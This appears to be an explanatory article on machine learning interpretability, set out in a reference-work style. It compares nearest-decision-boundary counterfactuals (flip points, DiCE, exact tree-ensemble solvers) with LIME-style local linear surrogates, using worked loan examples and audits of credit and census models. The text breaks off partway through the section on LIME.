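# Nearest-boundary counterfactuals and local linear surrogates as explanations of machine learning predictions

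## Decision boundaries and two ways to explain one prediction

A classifier is a machine learning model that sorts inputs into classes, such as emails into spam or not spam, or loan applications into approve or refuse. Modern classifiers can have millions or billions of parameters, and nobody can read the reasons for a decision directly from them. Since the mid-2010s, researchers have developed methods that explain one prediction at a time. Most of these methods treat the classifier as a black box, which means they send it inputs and record its outputs without examining how it computes them.

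One family of methods looks for the smallest change to the input that would alter the prediction. Another fits a simple linear formula to the model's outputs around the input and reports the formula's weights. Both depend on the geometry of the boundary between classes.

### Scores, boundaries and distances

A classifier's input is a list of numbers x = (x1, x2, ...), called features. For a loan application, these might be income, debt and years in the current job. The classifier is a function f that turns x into a score for each class, or into a single score when there are only two classes.

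The raw scores are called logits. The softmax function converts them into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total, so that the probabilities are positive and add up to 1. With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits. This difference is the log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, and it is 0 when the two classes are equally likely.

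Someone has to choose the threshold above which a probability becomes an "approve" decision, and training does not set it, as Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* notes. With a threshold of 0.8, an applicant whose probability is 0.7 is refused.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the classifier is tied between two classes. In *Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) call any point on the boundary a "flip point". For two classes, they write the boundary as z1(x) = 1/2, where z1 is the probability of the first class. With more classes, a boundary point between classes i and j is an input where those two probabilities are equal and all others are lower. If a bank sets its threshold at 0.8, its working boundary moves to the inputs where the probability of approval is exactly 0.8.

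Two more tools are necessary, the gradient and a measure of distance. The gradient of f at x lists how fast the score changes as each feature increases while the others stay fixed, and it points in the direction of steepest ascent. The L2, or Euclidean, distance is the straight-line distance, calculated as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between coordinates. The L1, or Manhattan, distance is the sum of the absolute differences. In an example from Google's glossary, the points (2, 2) and (5, −2) differ by 3 in one coordinate and 4 in the other, so their L2 distance is 5 and their L1 distance is 7.

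### What would have changed it, and what drove it

Someone who has been refused a loan can ask what would have changed the outcome. *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the standard example, in which the applicant earned £30,000 and the bank would have made the loan if they had earned £45,000. This is a counterfactual explanation. It describes an altered input, close to the original, that the model would have classified differently. It gives the applicant something to aim for, or grounds for complaint if the £30,000 was a clerical error.

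The same person can also ask what drove the actual decision, and the natural answer is a list of features with signed weights. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a customer to whom a model assigns an interest rate of 8%. A low debt ratio contributes −3 percentage points and a short credit history +11. The customer learns how much each feature lowered or raised the rate, but not what it would take to get a rate of 5%.

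The two questions are easy to confuse because both ask "why?". *Towards Unifying Feature Attribution and Counterfactual Explanations* (2020) separates them in causal terms: counterfactuals address whether a feature's value was necessary for the output, while weight-based methods tend to address whether it was sufficient. Wachter and colleagues go further and call the two approaches "generally incomparable". They are right in general, but the approaches coincide almost completely in one case, which is the best place to begin.

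### A linear loan example

Suppose a bank uses two features, both on some convenient scale, and the score

f(x) = 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 − 1.

The model approves an applicant when the score 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 − 1 is above 0, so the decision boundary is the straight line 0.8x1 + 0.6x2 = 1. An applicant with x = (0.5, 0.2) scores 0.4 + 0.12 − 1 = −0.48, and the model refuses her. If the score is a log-odds, her probability of approval is about 38%.

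How far is she from that line? Call the change to her features r and the weights w = (0.8, 0.6). To reach the boundary, the change has to add 0.48 to the score, so 0.8r1 + 0.6r2 = 0.48. Many changes do this. The shortest one under L2 runs parallel to w, because any part of r at right angles to w adds length and leaves the score where it was. So r is some multiple t of w, and t times ||w||² must equal 0.48, where ||w|| is the L2 length of w. In general the closest boundary point is

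x − f(x)w/||w||².

*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) uses this formula as the starting point for an algorithm that finds very small changes that fool image classifiers. In the loan example, ||w||² = 0.64 + 0.36 = 1, so r = 0.48 × (0.8, 0.6) = (0.384, 0.288), and the closest boundary point is (0.884, 0.488). The distance is |f(x)|/||w|| = 0.48, which equals the size of the score only because the weight vector has length 1. Doubling every weight and the constant would double the score but leave the boundary and the applicant's distance from it unchanged.

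With several classes and linear scores, the same calculation gives the distance to the boundary with each other class, which is the gap between the two scores divided by the length of the difference between their weight vectors. The smallest of these distances is the distance to the nearest boundary. The nearest boundary can be with a class other than the one with the second-highest score. For example, a class that trails by 0.3 with a weight difference of length 0.2 is 1.5 away, while a class that trails by 0.5 with a weight difference of length 1 is only 0.5 away.

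Under L1 the applicant gets different advice. L1 counts a unit of change equally in either feature, but that unit raises her score by 0.8 in the first feature and only 0.6 in the second. The smallest change that reaches the boundary therefore raises the first feature by 0.48/0.8 = 0.6, which takes her to (1.1, 0.2), and leaves the second unchanged. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues extend their method to other distances, including L∞, which counts only the largest single change. Under L∞, both features change by the same amount.

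| Distance to minimise | Closest boundary point | Change in x1 | Change in x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 (straight line) | (0.884, 0.488) | 0.384 | 0.288 |
| L1 (sum of changes) | (1.1, 0.2) | 0.6 | 0 |
| L∞ (largest change) | (0.843, 0.543) | 0.343 | 0.343 |

At any of these points the applicant is tied, and she is approved only if she moves slightly past it. There is no closest *approved* point, because another approved point is always closer. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* (2019) therefore calls the closest counterfactual of a continuous model ill-defined and looks for the boundary point itself. In practice, going slightly past the boundary solves the problem. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues stretch their final change by 2%, and doing that to the L2 answer here gives a score of +0.0096.

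A local linear surrogate is a linear model fitted to the black box's outputs in a region around one input. The best-known method is LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). To build a surrogate for the applicant, we sample inputs near (0.5, 0.2), compute their scores with the bank's model, and find the coefficients that minimize the squared errors. Because the bank's model is linear, the coefficients 0.8 and 0.6 with constant −1 fit it exactly. Any three samples that don't lie on one line are enough to find these values, regardless of how near the samples are or how they are weighted. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021), in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*, treat this as a sanity check that an explanation of a linear function should be proportional to the function's coefficients.

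Here both explanations carry the same information. The formula above gives the boundary point from the coefficients and the score. We can also recover the coefficients from the L2 boundary point and the score, because the change (0.384, 0.288) has the same 4-to-3 ratio as the coefficients, and its length and the score determine their size. The L1 boundary point carries less information because it changes only the first feature, so it doesn't show that the second counts for three quarters as much.

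The surrogate also depends on a convention for what counts as a nearby input. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that samples made by adding small continuous noise recover the weights of a linear model, while samples made by switching features on or off, with "off" meaning zero, recover each weight multiplied by the feature's value. For this applicant, the first method gives 0.8 and 0.6, the effects of a unit change in each feature, and the second gives 0.4 and 0.12, the amounts each feature contributes to her present score. Both pairs are correct, but a reader who mistakes these contributions for the effects of a unit change will greatly underestimate how much increasing the second feature would raise her score.

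### Distance as a choice

The table above shows three different "smallest" changes for one model and one applicant. The smallest change also depends on the units. If x1 were income in pounds and x2 years in a job, plain L1 would treat one pound and one year as equal steps, which is absurd. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each feature's change by that feature's median absolute deviation, the typical gap between a value in the data and the median, so that a change of a given size counts for less in features that vary a lot from person to person. Suppose that gap is 0.1 for the first feature and 0.2 for the second. The scaled distance to the boundary is then 0.6/0.1 = 6 through the first feature and 0.8/0.2 = 4 through the second, so the advice changes to (0.5, 1.0) even though the bank's model is the same.

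The choice of distance also changes the counterfactual on real data, so it's hard to call any one counterfactual *the* explanation without first justifying that choice. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade-point average (GPA), entrance exam score and race, then looked for the smallest change that would bring a student's prediction to the average. One student had a GPA of 3.1 and an exam score of 39.0. With race restricted to the values in the data, plain squared L2 distance gave a GPA of 1.5 and an exam score of 38.4. Adjusting that distance for how widely each feature varies gave 3.0 and 34.0. L1 distance scaled by median absolute deviations left the GPA unchanged and moved only the exam score, to 34.0. For another student, plain squared L2 distance gave an impossible GPA of −1.6.

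### When the boundary curves

Straight boundaries are the exception. Replace the bank's formula with

f(x) = 0.8x1 + 3x2² − 1.

The applicant at (0.5, 0.2) still scores −0.48, but the effect of the second feature now grows with its value. The gradient at her position is (0.8, 1.2), and a surrogate fitted to small symmetric noise around her has those coefficients, so the second feature looks 1.5 times as influential as the first. The closest boundary point under L2 is about (0.571, 0.426). Reaching it requires increasing the second feature by 0.226 and the first by 0.071, a ratio of more than 3 to 1.

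Neither answer is a mistake, because they describe the gradient at different points. *Revisiting DeepFool* (2023) states that the smallest change meets the boundary at a right angle, so it follows the gradient *at the boundary point*. The gradient there is (0.8, 2.55), which has the 3-to-1 proportions. The surrogate describes the slope at the applicant's position. *s-LIME* (2022), which modifies LIME's sampling, shows that its coefficients tend to the gradient at the explained input as the samples get closer to that input. The two gradients are equal when the boundary is straight and the score is linear, but they generally differ when the boundary is curved. Someone who used the surrogate to guess the boundary point would land on (0.685, 0.477), where the true score is +0.23, well past the boundary.

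The gap can be much wider than this. A random forest averages many decision trees, so its output is made of flat steps. A surrogate fitted closely enough around an input therefore gets coefficients of zero, even when a class boundary is a short distance away. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) gives a more general warning about methods whose feature scores add up to the model's output relative to some baseline, and whose scores for a sum of models equal the sum of each model's scores. For these methods, a positive score does not in general mean that raising the feature would raise the output. An applicant who raises a feature because its score is positive may therefore lower the output.

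Some researchers favor the nearest boundary point as the explanation because it shows exactly where the model's answer changes. Others prefer the surrogate because it covers a whole region and gives every feature a weight. A third group combines the two, for instance by finding the boundary and using its location to fit the linear model.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model does. Koriche and colleagues measure it by the average squared gap between a linear explanation and the model's outputs on sampled inputs. Stability is how little an explanation changes when the sampling, the input or the model changes slightly. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model misclassifies it. The search for one can be the same calculation as the search for a counterfactual, so researchers debate whether the two really differ. *The Intriguing Relation Between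 Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples* (Freiesleben, 2020) illustrates both with a loan application. In the counterfactual, an applicant learns that she would have been approved with €5,000 more in salary and one fewer outstanding loan. In the adversarial example, she gets approved by claiming two pets she doesn't own.

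## Explaining a prediction by the nearest point on the decision boundary

An explanation can be useful without describing how a model works. Wachter and colleagues say that a person affected by a decision may want an explanation to help them understand the decision, contest it, and learn what to change to get a different result next time. A refused loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 would have been enough can begin to do all three without the bank disclosing its model.

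A full description of the model wouldn't help her much anyway. Even the law-school network in the previous section, which is tiny by modern standards with two hidden layers of 20 neurons each, has 941 weights. A simplified description can be wrong about the model. Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) write in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* that explanations built on a simpler substitute model "lie" about the original, whereas a counterfactual shows an output that the original really gives. Anyone who can query the model can check a counterfactual by submitting the altered input.

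### Closest possible worlds

The idea comes from philosophy. In *Counterfactuals* (1973), David Lewis argued that a statement of the form "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true, roughly, if B happens in the worlds most similar to ours among all possible worlds where A happens. Wachter and colleagues combine this with a condition that some philosophers place on knowledge, that a person who knows something would not believe it if it were false. In their variant, a separate claim q explains a person's belief in p if the person would stop believing p if q were false.

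They give the example of someone who finds a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, even though star signs have nothing to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, a counterfactual about a classifier shows what the model's output depends on, which may have little to do with who repays loans.

The method doesn't require a causal model of the world, but it treats features as independent, so it can raise an applicant's income without changing anything else about her. Wachter and colleagues defend this when the explanation is used to check data, since a mistyped income doesn't alter the other entries on the form. The defense is weaker when the explanation is used as advice. An applicant who raises her income by changing jobs also resets her years in the current job, and the model may then refuse her for that.

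### From the closest world to a calculation

Training a model means adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the data. Wachter and colleagues use the same machinery with the weights held fixed and adjust the input instead. Given an input x, a target output y′ and a distance d, they look for the x′ that minimizes

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The squared term penalizes missing the target, d penalizes moving away from x, and λ (lambda) sets the exchange rate between them.

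The linear loan example shows why λ has to be large. The applicant's score is −0.48 and the boundary is at 0. With squared L2 distance, the minimum of the formula lies on the shortest line to the boundary, a fraction λ/(1 + λ) of the way along it. The search stops halfway with λ = 1, at a score of −0.24. It covers 90% of the distance with λ = 9 and 99% with λ = 99, but no finite λ reaches the boundary. Wachter and colleagues therefore keep raising λ and solving again until the output is close enough to the target. They also start from several random points and keep the best result, because the search can stop at a local minimum that isn't the lowest one.

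They recommend the L1 distance for d, with each feature scaled by its median absolute deviation. Minimizing L1 distance tends to leave most features unchanged, which keeps the explanation short, and using medians stops a few extreme values from distorting the scale. They tried it on a network that predicts diabetes risk from eight features for women of Pima heritage, with a target score of 0.5. For one woman, the counterfactual changed only her insulin level, to 154.3, which gave a score of 0.51.

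In the law-school data, race is 0 for white students and 1 for black students, but the search treated it as an ordinary number and proposed values such as 0.3 and −1.0. Wachter and colleagues fixed this by running the search once with each permitted value and keeping the closer counterfactual. With the scaled L1 distance, the counterfactuals for both black students in their table then changed the student's race to white, while those for the three white students left race unchanged. The changes for the black students are evidence that the network's predictions for them depend on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because each counterfactual describes only some of the things the prediction depends on.

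### Flip points

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary drop the penalty and make the boundary a constraint. With two classes, the closest flip point to x is the x̂ that solves

minimize ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to z1(x̂) = 1/2,

where z1 is again the probability of the first class and ‖ ‖ is whatever distance suits the data. With more classes, the closest flip point between classes i and j solves

minimize ‖x̂ − x‖ subject to zi(x̂) = zj(x̂) and zi(x̂) > zk(x̂) for every other class k.

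The inequality rules out points where, say, "3" and "8" have equal scores but "5" has a higher one. A classifier of handwritten digits has ten classes, so each image has nine closest flip points, one for each alternative digit.

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary aim at the boundary because, as the loan example showed, a continuous model has no closest *counterfactual*. The tied points don't have this problem. A continuous model's boundary contains every point that other boundary points close in on, so if there is a boundary at all, some point on it is at the minimum distance. Several points may share that distance, but the distance itself is unique. (The strict inequality for many classes lets the problem back in when the nearest point is a three-way tie. *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks* requires only that no other class scores higher, which removes it.)

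The objection is right about the usual verbal definition, "the closest input with a different output", but it applies much less to Wachter and colleagues' formula. That formula includes a target, and setting the target to 1/2 gives a penalty version of the flip-point problem. Wachter and colleagues used a standard gradient-based optimizer and enumerated only the two values of race, so Yousefzadeh and O'Leary are wrong to object that the method relies on enumeration, which would limit it to a few features. The main advantage of flip points is that they make the distance a definite property of each input, so it can be meaningfully compared between inputs.

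### Finding the boundary

If only one feature may change, the search runs along a line and bisection is enough. Bisection starts with one value on each side of the boundary, tests the midpoint, keeps the half whose ends get different classes, and repeats. An example is the curved loan model from the previous section, f(x) = 0.8x1 + 3x2² − 1, with the first feature fixed at 0.5. The model's output is refusal when the second feature is 0.2 and approval when it is 1.0. The successive midpoints are 0.6 (approval), 0.4 (refusal), 0.5 (approval) and 0.45 (narrow approval), so the crossing lies between 0.4 and 0.45. Ten halvings reduce the original gap of 0.8 to less than 0.001. The exact crossing is at 0.447, so the applicant needs a change of 0.247, slightly more than the 0.236 she needs when both features can change.

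Bisection finds a boundary crossing, but it may not be the nearest one. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries*, most lines between images cross the boundary at most once, but some cross it several times.

When several features can change, the problem needs a constrained optimizer. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary recommend interior-point methods, which use the gradients of the scores to satisfy the tie condition while reducing the distance. The input itself is a natural starting point, since the answer should be nearby. Further constraints are easy to add:

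- Upper and lower limits keep pixel values or ages within a possible range.
- A categorical feature such as occupation becomes a set of 0/1 variables, one for each category, exactly one of which must equal 1.
- A feature that the person can't change keeps its present value.

The 0/1 variables make the search slower. On a 2017 MacBook, finding one closest flip point took under a second for image and breast cancer data and about five seconds for census data with many categories.

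The optimizer sometimes gets stuck at the start. Far from the boundary, a network's output can be almost flat, so the gradient gives little direction. In a network with many layers, gradients can also shrink toward zero or become very large as they pass through the layers. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2020), in *Deep learning interpretation*, address this with a homotopy method, which solves an easy problem and gradually deforms it into the hard one. They first alter the network so that the input x is itself a flip point. To do this, they change the constants in the last layer by the smallest amount that makes the two classes tie at x, and they stretch the neurons' response curves so that no slope is too steep or too flat. They then return the altered parameters to their true values in up to ten equal steps, which moves the boundary from x to its real position. After each step, they solve for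 the closest flip point again, starting from the previous one.

None of this guarantees finding the closest flip point. The problem is non-convex, so a method can stop at a local minimum, where every small move along the boundary increases the distance even though a nearer boundary point exists elsewhere. *Investigating Decision Boundaries* reports that three software packages and the homotopy method almost always reached the same point, and that interior-point methods found a closer one for fewer than 5% of images. This is encouraging, but methods that all start at or near the same input can also reach the same point without it being the closest. The distance they report is therefore an upper limit on the distance to the boundary. One query can confirm that a proposed change brings the input to the boundary, but it is still an assumption that no smaller change would do so.

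### Searching without gradients

These optimizers need gradients, and an outsider who can only submit inputs doesn't have them. Laugel, Lesot and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, designed a search called Growing Spheres for this situation. It uses no training data and no knowledge of the model, only its predicted classes:

1. Sample many points in a small ball around the input. If the model puts any of them in a different class, halve the radius and repeat until it doesn't.
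2. Sample the same number of points in a thin shell around that ball, then in the next shell out, and so on, until the model puts one in a different class. Keep the closest such point.
3. Reset that point's features to their original values one at a time, starting with the smallest change, and stop just before the class changes back.

Laugel and colleagues applied this method to a random forest that uses 58 features to predict whether an article on the website Mashable will get more than 1,400 shares. The forest predicted that "The White House is Looking for a Few Good Coders" would be unpopular. According to the explanation, the prediction would change if the least popular Mashable article that this one referred to had 2,016 more shares and the best-performing articles with the same keywords averaged 913 more. Across 11,893 test articles, no explanation changed more than 17 features, and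 80% changed nine or fewer.

Laugel and colleagues also tried the method on a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 8s from 9s. Many of the changed pixels were in the bottom left, where closing a loop turns a 9 into an 8, but other changes made no visual sense, and the resulting images were not proper digits. They accept this because their aim is to show what the classifier does, including what it has learned badly.

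How close random sampling gets to the *nearest* boundary point depends heavily on the number of features. Suppose the boundary is flat and each shell gets 10,000 samples, the number Laugel and colleagues used. With 58 features, the sample that points most nearly toward the boundary is still about 60 degrees off the shortest direction, so the shell has to grow to about twice the true distance before a sample crosses. With the 784 pixels of a digit image, almost all random directions are nearly at right angles to the shortest one, and the shell has to grow to about seven times the true distance. Sampling many thin shells helps somewhat, and step 3 removes some of the excess, but the result can still be far from minimal.

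### Exact answers for trees and piecewise-linear networks

Random forests and other tree ensembles compare features with fixed thresholds, which divide each feature's range into intervals. The ensemble's output is constant within each combination of intervals, so gradients don't help. An exhaustive search could in principle find the exact answer by checking every combination and keeping the nearest one with the right class. But five features with 20 thresholds each already give 21⁵ combinations, or about 4 million, and realistic models have far too many to list.

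Parmentier and Vidal (2021), in *Optimal Counterfactual Explanations in Tree Ensembles*, wrote the search as a mixed-integer program called OCEAN, an optimization problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. A 0/1 variable for each level of each tree records whether the altered input goes left or right. Linear constraints ensure that a single set of feature values is consistent with the choices in all the trees. The solver calculates the least possible distance for whole groups of choices and discards every group that can't beat the best answer so far. When no groups are left, that answer is provably optimal. Parmentier and Vidal report solutions within seconds for ensembles of hundreds of trees on data with more than 50 features.

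In their view, heuristic searches, which give no such guarantee, can miss the most natural explanation, can give the same person different answers depending on where the search starts, and are hard to adapt when someone adds a constraint. The errors can also be unfair. Khouna, Emine and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles*, note that a heuristic may give one applicant close to the smallest possible change and another a change far larger than necessary. They cite experiments in which heuristic answers required changes more than ten times as large as needed.

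Khouna and colleagues also provide a faster solver, CPCF, which uses constraint programming, a technique that repeatedly rules out values inconsistent with the constraints. CPCF records only which interval each numerical feature falls in, so it doesn't handle exact values during the search. They compared it with three other exact methods on ten datasets, with a limit of 15 minutes per search. For random forests of 100 trees that average their trees' probabilities, CPCF's median time to a proven optimum ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds across the datasets, and OCEAN's ranged from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds. Much of the difference came from setting up the problem, and the solvers themselves ran at similar speeds. In forests where each tree casts a single vote, a 2025 method by Raevskaya and Lehtonen, which encodes the problem in true/false variables, was usually faster than either.

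A flip point in Yousefzadeh and O'Leary's sense may not exist for these models, because a forest's probability can jump from 0.48 to 0.53 at a threshold without ever being 0.5. The exact solvers therefore require the desired class to score higher than the others by a small margin.

Even a provably nearest counterfactual can be implausible, which is a weakness in the goal itself. Khouna and colleagues checked the optimal counterfactuals with an isolation forest, an outlier detector that flags points which a few random splits can separate from the rest of the data. At least half of the counterfactuals passed as plausible on eight of the ten datasets, including 96% on census data. But only 22% passed on a breast cancer dataset and 18% on measurements of wheat seeds, so the nearest input with a different class was usually an outlier there. Requiring plausibility as a constraint brings the share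 to 100%, but it raised CPCF's median times to between 9 and 43 seconds, and the resulting counterfactuals are at least as far from the original input as the unconstrained ones.

Exact search is also possible for neural networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged. For a fixed pattern of on and off units, the network is linear, and finding the nearest boundary point in that region is a convex problem that a solver can handle reliably. Using one 0/1 variable per unit turns the full search into another mixed-integer program. This search can be difficult because the number of on/off patterns can double with every unit. A network with 40 hidden units, as many as the law-school network, has up to 2⁴⁰ patterns, or about a trillion, although many can't occur and a good solver discards most of the others in groups.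 For today's much larger networks, approximate search is usually the only practical choice.

### Distance as a measure of confidence

A prediction is less trustworthy if a small change to the input would alter it. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary tested whether the distance to the closest flip point identifies mistakes better than the network's softmax probability does. They trained two networks, each on a different half of the 60,000 training images in MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Each network misclassified a little over 2% of the half it hadn't seen, giving more than 1,400 mistakes in total to study.

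One misclassified image was an 8 that a network labeled "3" with a probability of 98%. Its closest flip point with "8" was 0.16 away. The next closest, with "5" and "2", were 0.56 and 0.58 away, so the distances gave reason to doubt the label and indicated the correct one. Mistakes were almost always close to the boundary, and for every misclassified image close to a flip point, the correct class was the nearest alternative or tied for nearest. The softmax probabilities were much less helpful, because more than 73% of the mistakes had a probability of at least 80%.

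The results on breast cancer data were similar. The average distance to the decision boundary was 0.022 for mistakes in the test set and 0.103 for correct predictions, while the network gave every wrong prediction a probability of at least 97.4%. However, there were only about six mistakes, because the test set was a fifth of 569 samples and the network classified 94.7% of it correctly.

The same distances help identify which training examples matter most. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a new network on only the 9,463 MNIST images closest to the boundary, about 15% of the training set, and it reached 97.9% accuracy on the test set. Networks trained on the same number of randomly chosen images averaged 96.2%, and a network trained on the images farthest from the boundary reached 90.6%. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also used flip points as extra training data. Adding one, with the correct label,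 for each training image the network misclassified raised test accuracy from 98.2% to 98.6%.

### Auditing credit and income models

*Auditing and Debugging Deep Learning Models via Decision Boundaries* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2020) uses flip points to write explanation reports for individuals. The reports include the closest flip point and *constrained* flip points, for which only chosen features may change. One test used 10,459 credit records from the scoring company FICO. The network rated the first person in the dataset a bad risk. Changing any one of the 20 features alone could not reverse this rating, and changing two could do so for only 29 of the 190 possible pairs. When all the features were allowed to change, the closest flip point differed from the person's record in five.

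| Feature | Present value | Closest flip point | With whole-number counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age of accounts, in months | 84 | 105.6 | 111.2 |
| Satisfactory accounts | 20 | 24.1 | 24 |
| Months since last delinquency | 2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Accounts opened in the last 12 months | 1 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Revolving credit burden | 33 | 19.4 | 8.5 |

Nobody can have 24.1 accounts, so the last column requires whole numbers for the counts. This changes the result more than rounding the counts would. The other features can no longer take their most convenient values, so the credit burden has to fall to 8.5 instead of 19.4.

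Taken literally, the third row means that a *more* recent missed payment would help this person. This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the model has learned something strange, and flip points have been most useful to auditors in cases like this.

A network trained on 30,000 credit card clients gives a clearer example. It predicted the test data with 81.8% accuracy, slightly better than an earlier linear model. For the first client, who owed $3,913 on her current bill, the network predicted a default. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary varied only that bill and found that the prediction reversed at −$2,310,000, meaning the bank would have to owe her more than two million dollars. The network still predicted a default with a bill of zero, when she would have nothing to default on. The training data contained no such cases, so accuracy measured on similar data couldn't have revealed the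 problem.

Flip points can also reveal a dependence that the probabilities don't show. In the Adult census dataset, the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For a 25-year-old Black man who had left school after 11th grade, the network gave a probability of 0.9989 that he earned less. Changing his recorded race moved this by no more than 0.0007, which makes race look irrelevant. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary then held his education fixed and searched for the closest flip point. It had an age of 41.9 and a working week of 44.3 hours when his race was recorded as Black, but an age of 32.4 and a week of 42.4 hours when it was recorded as Asian. The other changes were the same in both cases.

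Part of the reason is that softmax compresses differences near 0 and 1. A fall in probability from 0.9989 to 0.9982 looks negligible, but it lowers the log-odds from 6.8 to 6.3. An auditor who compared log-odds might have noticed the effect without searching for a boundary. The flip points express the effect in years of age, which is easier to understand. However, this example covers only one man, and neither search is guaranteed to find the closest point.

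A single bad search affects an audit of a whole group less than an explanation of one prediction. Among people in the dataset whose native country was Mexico, the closest flip point differed in sex for 40% of the women but fewer than 1% of the men. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also tried to use flip points to repair a bias. Removing 70% of the younger clients from the credit card training data made age the third most influential feature in changing the network's decisions. Adding flip points to the training data, with labels that contradicted the age effect, moved age down to 11th place, and accuracy rose from 80.83% to 80.9%.

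### Several answers instead of one

Reporting a single nearest point can falsely suggest that it is special. Suppose a model refuses everyone inside a circle of radius 1. An applicant at the center is equally far from every point on the boundary, so there are infinitely many closest flip points and no reason to prefer any of them. If she were 0.01 to the right of the center, there would be a single closest flip point, 0.99 away. The point on the opposite side would be 1.01 away and describe the opposite change. She would be told only about the first because of a 2% difference in distance, which is well within the arbitrariness of any choice of units.

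Wachter and colleagues anticipate this. They say that several varied counterfactuals will often be more helpful than the single closest one, since the closest may involve something the person can't change. They suggest using the different local minima that their random restarts produce. Mothilal and colleagues instead search for a whole set of counterfactuals at once and reward the set for being varied. Their method, DiCE (Diverse Counterfactual Explanations), looks for k examples c1, ..., ck that minimize

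average prediction penalty + λ1 × average distance from x − λ2 × det(K).

K is a table of similarities with the entry 1/(1 + distance between ci and cj) in row i and column j, and det is its determinant, a number that falls to 0 when two examples are identical. For two examples a distance d apart, the determinant is 1 − 1/(1 + d)². This is 0.75 when d = 1 and 0.99 when d = 9, so most of the increase comes from the first bit of separation, and pushing examples much further apart adds little.

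The prediction penalty also differs from Wachter and colleagues' squared error. It is positive until the log-odds in favor of the desired class reach 1, a probability of about 73%, and zero beyond that, so DiCE examples tend to lie some way past the boundary. They require larger changes than a point on the boundary would, but they give the applicant a margin.

Mothilal and colleagues tested the method on 500 inputs from each of four datasets, covering income, two kinds of credit decision and bail. Nearly all of DiCE's examples were valid, meaning that they changed the prediction, even when the researchers asked for ten at a time. Random restarts did much worse on the bail data, never producing more than six different valid examples for any input. On the LendingClub loan data, DiCE's examples were up to 11 times as varied in their numerical features as those of the alternatives. They were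 also farther from the original input, which is unavoidable because only one example can be the closest.

To test whether more examples give a better picture of the model, Mothilal and colleagues approximated a reader with a simple rule that assigns any new input to the class of the nearest example the reader has seen, either the original or one of the counterfactuals. They scored the rule's guesses near the original input by F1, which combines the share of desired outcomes the rule finds with the share of its positive guesses that are right, on a scale from 0 to 1. On income data, four DiCE examples gave an F1 of 0.44, against 0.19 for a LIME surrogate fitted to 5,000 samples, but LIME did better in some of the LendingClub tests. Even a handful of counterfactuals could compete with a fitted linear model, although an F1 of 0.44 is not high and the rule is only a rough guess at how people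 reason.

A varied set of counterfactuals can still be unusable. One LendingClub borrower with an income of $69,996 received four counterfactuals, with incomes ranging from $61,477 to $130,572. All four raised the loan's grade from D to A or B, but LendingClub assigns that grade, not the borrower. In the income data, nearly 80% of the counterfactuals changed the person's education, and more than a third of those were impossible because they added a higher degree without raising the person's age or took a degree away. Mothilal and colleagues filter out such cases after the search, using causal rules that someone has to supply.

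## Explaining a prediction by a linear model fitted around it

A model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply near one input. A document classifier can use thousands of words, but only a few may matter for any one document. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) built LIME on this idea in *Why Should I Trust You?* They limit the linear surrogate to a few features so that people can read its weights.

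One example in the LIME paper is a model that predicts flu. For one patient, LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for flu and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor who knows nothing about machine learning can compare this list with what they know about flu to decide whether to trust the prediction. A counterfactual that changed only the headache wouldn't show how the other two symptoms affected the prediction.

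Ribeiro and colleagues want an explanation to be readable and to have local fidelity, meaning that it matches the model's behavior near the input. It's hard to explain a whole model both readably and faithfully, because even a linear model is hard to read if hundreds of features contribute. Near one input, a few features may be enough, and they don't have to be the ones that matter most to the model overall.

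Inspecting explanations can expose problems that test accuracy misses. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts in a Christian newsgroup from posts in an atheist one. It classified 94% of the held-out test posts correctly. For one post, LIME gave large weights to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from email headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheist class. The test posts had the same headers, so accuracy on them couldn't reveal the problem.

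### The objective

LIME first translates the input into *interpretable features*, which are on/off switches for parts a person can recognize. A switch can stand for the presence of a word in a document, or for a superpixel (a patch of similar neighboring pixels) in an image. The classifier itself may use quite different features. Here x is the original input, z is an altered input, and z′ is the row of switches for z, with 1 for on and 0 for off. The original input has all its switches on.

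LIME looks for the explanation g that minimizes

L(f, g, πx) + Ω(g).

- f is the black-box model's output, usually the probability of one class. With several classes, LIME explains each one separately.
- g is the surrogate. The general framework also allows small decision trees, but LIME normally uses a linear formula, with one weight per switch.
- πx(z) is the weight of an altered input, which falls with its distance D from the original: πx(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²). The kernel width σ sets how fast it falls. A sample has weight 1 at distance 0, about 0.37 at distance σ and about 0.02 at distance 2σ.
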